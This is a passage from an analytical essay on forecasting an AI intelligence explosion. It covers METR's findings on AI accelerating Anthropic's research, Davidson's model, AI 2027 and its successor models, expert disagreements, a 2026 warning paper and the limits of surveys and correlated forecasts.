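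Losses could plausibly grow in this way in a company with more agents to coordinate and more results to judge, and they would resemble Trammell's ceiling on parallel research. METR has not seen them yet. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more of them. Each experiment still has to wait for its training run. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though staff saw "signs of life".

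Lambert's argument and METR's finding are compatible because friction may not become serious until after the coming year. Outsiders can't judge how likely that is, since Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

The simplest way to narrow down the shape of the curve further is to repeat the index every six months with harder benchmarks, because models are close to the maximum score on many of the present ones, which could hide an acceleration. The series should include unreleased models, dated from when most employees could first use them. METR has already recorded these dates, which would also show whether the time between generations is shrinking.

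AI's contribution needs to be tracked separately over time. The usual method is to randomly choose which developers can use AI, but METR found that developers had become too reluctant to work without it. Randomly varying teams' computing power, as Cunningham and colleagues suggest, may therefore be easier. Kwa also wants to know how researchers now divide their time and how much of their code is padding.

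The most useful data series may already exist, since the redacted material includes Anthropic's estimates of its own algorithmic progress. If Anthropic published only the yearly growth rate, as a multiple of the 2024 rate, outsiders could see whether it was still rising without learning which methods had raised it.

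## Forecasting models and expert judgement

AI companies keep much of their data secret, so forecasters have to guess many of the numbers they need to estimate when an intelligence explosion might happen. A simulation turns these guesses into dates. The modeller chooses starting values for chips, researchers and software, sets rules for how they grow, and picks a milestone such as fully automated AI research. The computer applies the rules month by month until the simulation reaches the milestone. Modellers usually repeat this thousands of times with different values and report the median date.

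### Davidson's compute-centric model

Tom Davidson published an influential simulation of AI automation in 2023. It starts with an estimate, based on the human brain, of the effective compute needed to train AI that can do every cognitive task. AI that can do only 20 per cent of the tasks needs less. Higher spending, better chips and better algorithms raise effective compute, so AI takes over more tasks. Some of those tasks are in AI research, so effective compute then grows faster. Davidson defined takeoff time as the time between 20 and 100 per cent automation, and his median estimate was about three years.

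Suppose that going from 20 to 100 per cent takes 10,000 times as much effective compute. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, takeoff lasts four years. If automation raises the growth to 100-fold a year halfway through, takeoff lasts three. In this example, the length of takeoff depends more on the size of the compute gap, which nobody has measured, than on the feedback from automation.

Davidson's model predicted human-level AI in 2040 with his own settings, according to *AI Futures Model* (2025), which describes a newer simulation by the AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than he had expected. With updated figures, his model's median dates fall in the late 2020s or early 2030s, so new inputs alone moved the date by about ten years.

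### AI 2027 and its runaway curve

In April 2025 the nonprofit AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a detailed scenario. The group's *Our first project* summarises the scenario, in which AI automates all coding in early 2027 and an intelligence explosion follows late that year.

Most of the team did not expect events to move so fast. Lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 by publication. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by another co-author, suggests reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario. FutureSearch, which contributed forecasts to the project, considered early dates less likely than the authors did. Yet in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), co-author Eli Lifland says the whole team saw 2027 as close to the most likely single year. This is compatible with a later median. If someone gives 2027 a 20 per cent chance, 2028 15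 per cent, 2029 10 per cent and 2030 8 per cent, 2027 is the most likely year but the median is 2030.

One of the models behind the scenario extrapolated METR's time horizons to the length a superhuman coder would need. In its super-exponential version, each doubling of the horizon took 10 per cent less time than the last. The blogger titotal objected that this curve reached infinity at almost the same date whatever the starting horizon.

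The table shows why. It assumes that the first doubling takes five months and asks when the horizon reaches one month of full-time work.

| Starting horizon | Super-exponential | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 31 months | 47 months |
| 1 second | 43 months | 96 months |
| 1 millionth of a second | 49 months | 196 months |

On the super-exponential curve, infinitely many doublings fit into 50 months, so even an absurdly low starting point delays the result by only a year and a half. The result therefore depends mostly on the assumed 10 per cent shrinkage in doubling time and very little on the measured horizons.

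The AI Futures Project defends a super-exponential trend because it expects the horizon to eventually become infinite, but that expectation does not determine when the curve should start to bend, or how sharply.

The choice of curve was only one of the model's problems. Even the slower, exponential version gave an early date for a superhuman coder with median settings, September 2028, compared with January 2027 for the super-exponential version. The AI Futures Project later found that it had unintentionally left out diminishing returns. In the old model, if AI doubled the speed of software research once, software efficiency would grow twice as fast forever.

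### The AI Futures Model

The replacement model, published in December 2025, forecast the superhuman coder for December 2031. About two years of the five-year delay came from weaker effects of early automation, including corrections for diminishing returns and a bug. New parameter estimates, slower growth in computing power and staff, and the need for computing power to run experiments each added about a year.

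The model has three stages. AI first automates coding. It then develops "research taste", the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them, until it matches the best human researcher. The modellers call an AI at this level a superhuman AI researcher, and a company that has one no longer needs human researchers. In the last stage, AI improves itself until it approaches the limits of intelligence or runs short of computing power.

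Whether the last stage becomes explosive depends largely on whether taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. In the median case it does not. If taste were the only thing improving, each doubling of research speed would take 20 per cent longer than the one before. Successive doublings got shorter in 38 per cent of the simulations. More chips and better coding can still speed up research in the median case, so that case does not rule out superintelligence.

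Only some of the settings rest on data, and the AI Futures Project calls the rest intuitive guesses. The shape of the horizon trend has one of the largest effects on the forecast. With Kokotajlo's other settings unchanged, replacing the super-exponential trend with an exponential one moves the forecast for full coding automation five years later, to 2034. Using the faster doubling time of recent years, about four months, moves the exponential forecast up to 2030.

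The horizon an automated coder would need is another guess. Kokotajlo cut his estimate from three years of work to one because a new Claude model had impressed him (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). The change removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his estimate of the current pace.

By August 2026 the modellers preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up coding. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) assume that the speed-up minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated a current speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required speed-up of 20. The speed-up minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings and gives a date of May 2028. If the current speed-up were only 1.2, the top of the range METR had measured in a trial, the date would be about a year later, though METR thought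 its trial had underestimated the effect.

Kokotajlo's median forecast for full coding automation moved from late 2029 to November 2027 in the eight months to August. Lifland's median was January 2030, with a 10 per cent chance that automation would not arrive before October 2070.

### The November update

METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast changed the forecasts again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from it that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, the chance of so large an effect by November was below 4 per cent even in the most aggressive version of their model. They now all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

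| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Research taste keeps improving at the recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Trend in how much each extra point of capability speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
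| Trend in the speed-up that AI researchers report | Mid-2028 |

The first method, discarding the runs that disagree with METR, is weaker than it looks because it keeps only a small part of a model that had just failed a test. The equations that made the remaining runs rare may also be wrong, and Lifland and colleagues say they have not worked out why the model missed. METR would also not have been surprised by a true speed-up of 1.3, which the model considered much less unlikely than METR's estimate.

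Comparisons with the AI 2027 scenario are also mixed. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, first put measured progress at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, then at about 75 per cent with later data, so capabilities had grown more slowly than predicted. But AI's contribution to research had apparently grown faster, since the 1.7-fold acceleration is five months ahead of the scenario.

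### Erdil, Kokotajlo and Patel

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, estimates a chance of around 20 per cent that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50 per cent. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) expected the two to debate but found that they agreed on more than he had thought. Both consider even the lower figure high enough to demand a serious plan.

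Erdil doubts that better AI could keep finding large improvements with a fixed stock of chips and roughly fixed real-world data. He co-wrote the study that put r at 1.4 for image recognition, but he thinks the evidence does not justify high confidence in a feedback loop that continues through many orders of magnitude. His median estimate for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo thinks companies are close to fully automating AI research, and that this is slightly more likely than not to happen in 2027. He thinks progress will then probably accelerate a lot, and he expects that acceleration to remove current weaknesses, such as AI's need for far more data than people need.

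The gap between them could come from modest disagreements about two steps. For illustration, someone who sees a 50 per cent chance of automation in time, and a 40 per cent chance of a large explosion after it, would put the chance of both at 20 per cent. Someone who chose 80 and 65 per cent would put it at 52 per cent. Evidence about automation alone therefore cannot resolve the disagreement.

Dwarkesh Patel's case for superintelligence by 2030 depends on an analogy with mathematics. AI systems went from failing at four-digit addition in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours in 2026. Ord has argued that they still show little sign of asking deep questions or founding new fields. Patel replies that this matters less in AI research, where companies want methods that work and do not need a theory that explains them. He thinks much of this research is persistently combining known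 ideas. A researcher told him that the Transformer could have been invented two years earlier from ideas that already existed.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answers a reader who uses AI at work every day and sees nothing like this. He agrees that current systems are worse than people at almost everything, but claims that AI unusually good at AI research could fit the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6 into one year. That progress took about six years, so he is predicting a far larger acceleration than the doubling METR reported.

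Another critic, Cindy Wu, objected that most of the work lies in turning vague goals into measures that AI cannot exploit. Patel proposed measures such as a model's prediction error on unseen text and how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. He also cited a study he had funded, in which better data explained more of the progress in pretraining since 2019 than better model designs did. The data had improved mainly through filtering and synthetic text, which AI researchers can produce without expertise in other fields.

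This is a good answer to the claim that AI research has no objective measures, but it is less convincing about speed. One of his proposed tests is whether a model trained only on text from before 1700 could work out general relativity. Every attempt would require training a new model, which can be slow and expensive.

Lee and Thompson (2026), in *The five most important debates in AI right now*, list conditions that would have to hold if recursive self-improvement were near. These include AI moving from narrow to open-ended tasks, and engineers handing over more work to it without a loss of quality. The conditions are useful signs of automation, but they could all hold even if r is below 1 and progress later slows.

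### The September warning

On 28 September 2026, 22 authors published a paper warning that automated AI research could set off an intelligence explosion. They included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. They wrote in a personal capacity (Stan, 2026, *The window for action may close*).

GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* summarises the argument that only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI, and automation could add the equivalent of millions more. The authors want governments to place auditors inside AI companies, require reports on how much research AI does, and prepare ways to slow or stop it. They do not say an explosion is certain. Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, reports that they list limited computing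 power, diminishing returns and slow training runs among the things that could prevent one.

Sina's *AI一年进展或压缩到五周，辛顿、 Bengio等22位顶尖学者联名警告* (2026) reports that the paper cites central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 from three areas of AI research. If AI did all the research, r stayed at that level and no new bottleneck appeared, progress could become ten times faster in about a year and a half, so that a year's advances would take about five weeks.

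The timing is sensitive to r even within that range. In the simple model without duplicated effort, if the first doubling of efficiency takes four months, progress becomes ten times faster after 33 months when r is 1.2 and after 13 months when r is 1.9. Davidson and Houlden's wider range also includes values below 1, at which progress would slow down.

The paper found no evidence that an explosion had begun. Three weeks later, Clark (2026) wrote in *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun*, a newsletter introducing his lecture to the International Monetary Fund, that it was evident that "we're in the early stages of the singularity". He pointed to AI starting to work at the frontier of science, sometimes autonomously. His claim is about importance and speed, and it doesn't specify a growth law. He called the lecture "Inside the Event Horizon", so the black-hole metaphor is still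 used at a leading AI company.

### Does the explosion question decide much?

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take automated AI research seriously, but do not assume that it will lead to superintelligence. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones.

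This view is compatible with a software intelligence explosion, because a company could improve its algorithms enormously while hospitals and courts changed slowly. It is a stronger objection to forecasts of rapid economic growth. It is less reassuring about harms that don't depend on institutions adopting anything, such as cyberattacks.

The economist Noah Smith doubts that the question matters much. He may be right for someone judging whether AI will eventually transform the economy, since steady exponential progress could do that too. The question matters more to a regulator, who needs to know whether the progress expected over the next ten years could happen in one.

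### What surveys can measure

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at leading companies were. One company researcher defended the word "singularity", saying, "I view it as an event horizon".

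These numbers do not represent AI researchers in general. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, some of whom they found by searching for papers on "intelligence explosion" and "recursive self-improvement". Ten of the 25 participants came through recommendations and professional contacts. The definition participants heard also described an explosion as exponential growth in capabilities, so someone who expected no super-exponential growth could still have agreed that an explosion was coming.

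In a pilot survey, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI progress was to become more than three times as fast if AI matched top human researchers on various research tasks by 2027. This question separates the effect of automating research from its date, which most forecasts combine. But the pilot included only eight AI forecasting experts and ten generalist forecasters, too few to represent either group.

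In larger surveys, the wording of questions has affected the answers. The AI Futures Project reports that in a 2023 survey of AI academics, the median date for machines to outperform people at every task was 2047, but the median for full automation of every occupation was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the 69-year gap suggests many respondents had no settled view. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, the median machine-learning researcher gave about even odds that the argument for an intelligence explosion was broadly correct. The argument was that if AI did nearly all research, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years.

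### How independent the judgements are

Many of these opinions draw on the same few facts. The September warning and Patel's essay both cite Anthropic's report that AI led 26 per cent of its research work, and the AI Futures Project extrapolated Anthropic's automation figures. Patel and the AI Futures Project revised their views within days of each other in response to METR's assessment. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, a survey of the reactions, Mowshowitz (2026) asks why people had needed METR's assessment before they believed what the companies were already saying. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent.

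The forecasters also influence one another. Kokotajlo lengthened one of his estimates partly out of deference to Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt. The November update uses a simple model by Davidson, and Patel thanks Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote AI 2027, for help with his essay. In August, the AI Futures Project was encouraged that three methods gave similar dates, but the same people had chosen the settings for all three.

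When the errors of n equally good forecasters have a correlation of c, a standard formula shows that their average is only as accurate as that of n/(1 + (n - 1)c) independent forecasters. With 22 people and a correlation of 0.5, that is about 1.9 independent forecasters. Nobody knows the real correlation among the people who signed the September warning, but if it is 0.5, a thousand more signatures would not raise that number above 2.

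AI company staff have information that outsiders lack, but they also have an interest in making their technology seem powerful. Lermen (2026) advises caution with public statements from commercial laboratories, including Clark's estimate of a 60 per cent chance that AI research will happen without human involvement by the end of 2028. A commercial interest does not make an estimate wrong. Pachocki and Clark also signed a paper calling for government powers to restrict their own companies, which is harder to explain as advertising.

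Forecasts with dates and numbers are a better test, because events can contradict them. Davidson's 2023 settings assumed slower progress in computing power and algorithms than occurred, AI 2027 predicted faster progress than occurred on most of its measures for 2025, and the August 2026 model gave very low odds to the acceleration that METR reported in November. These errors suggest that the published ranges were too narrow. They go in both directions, so they do not show that forecasters as a group are too excitable or too cautious.
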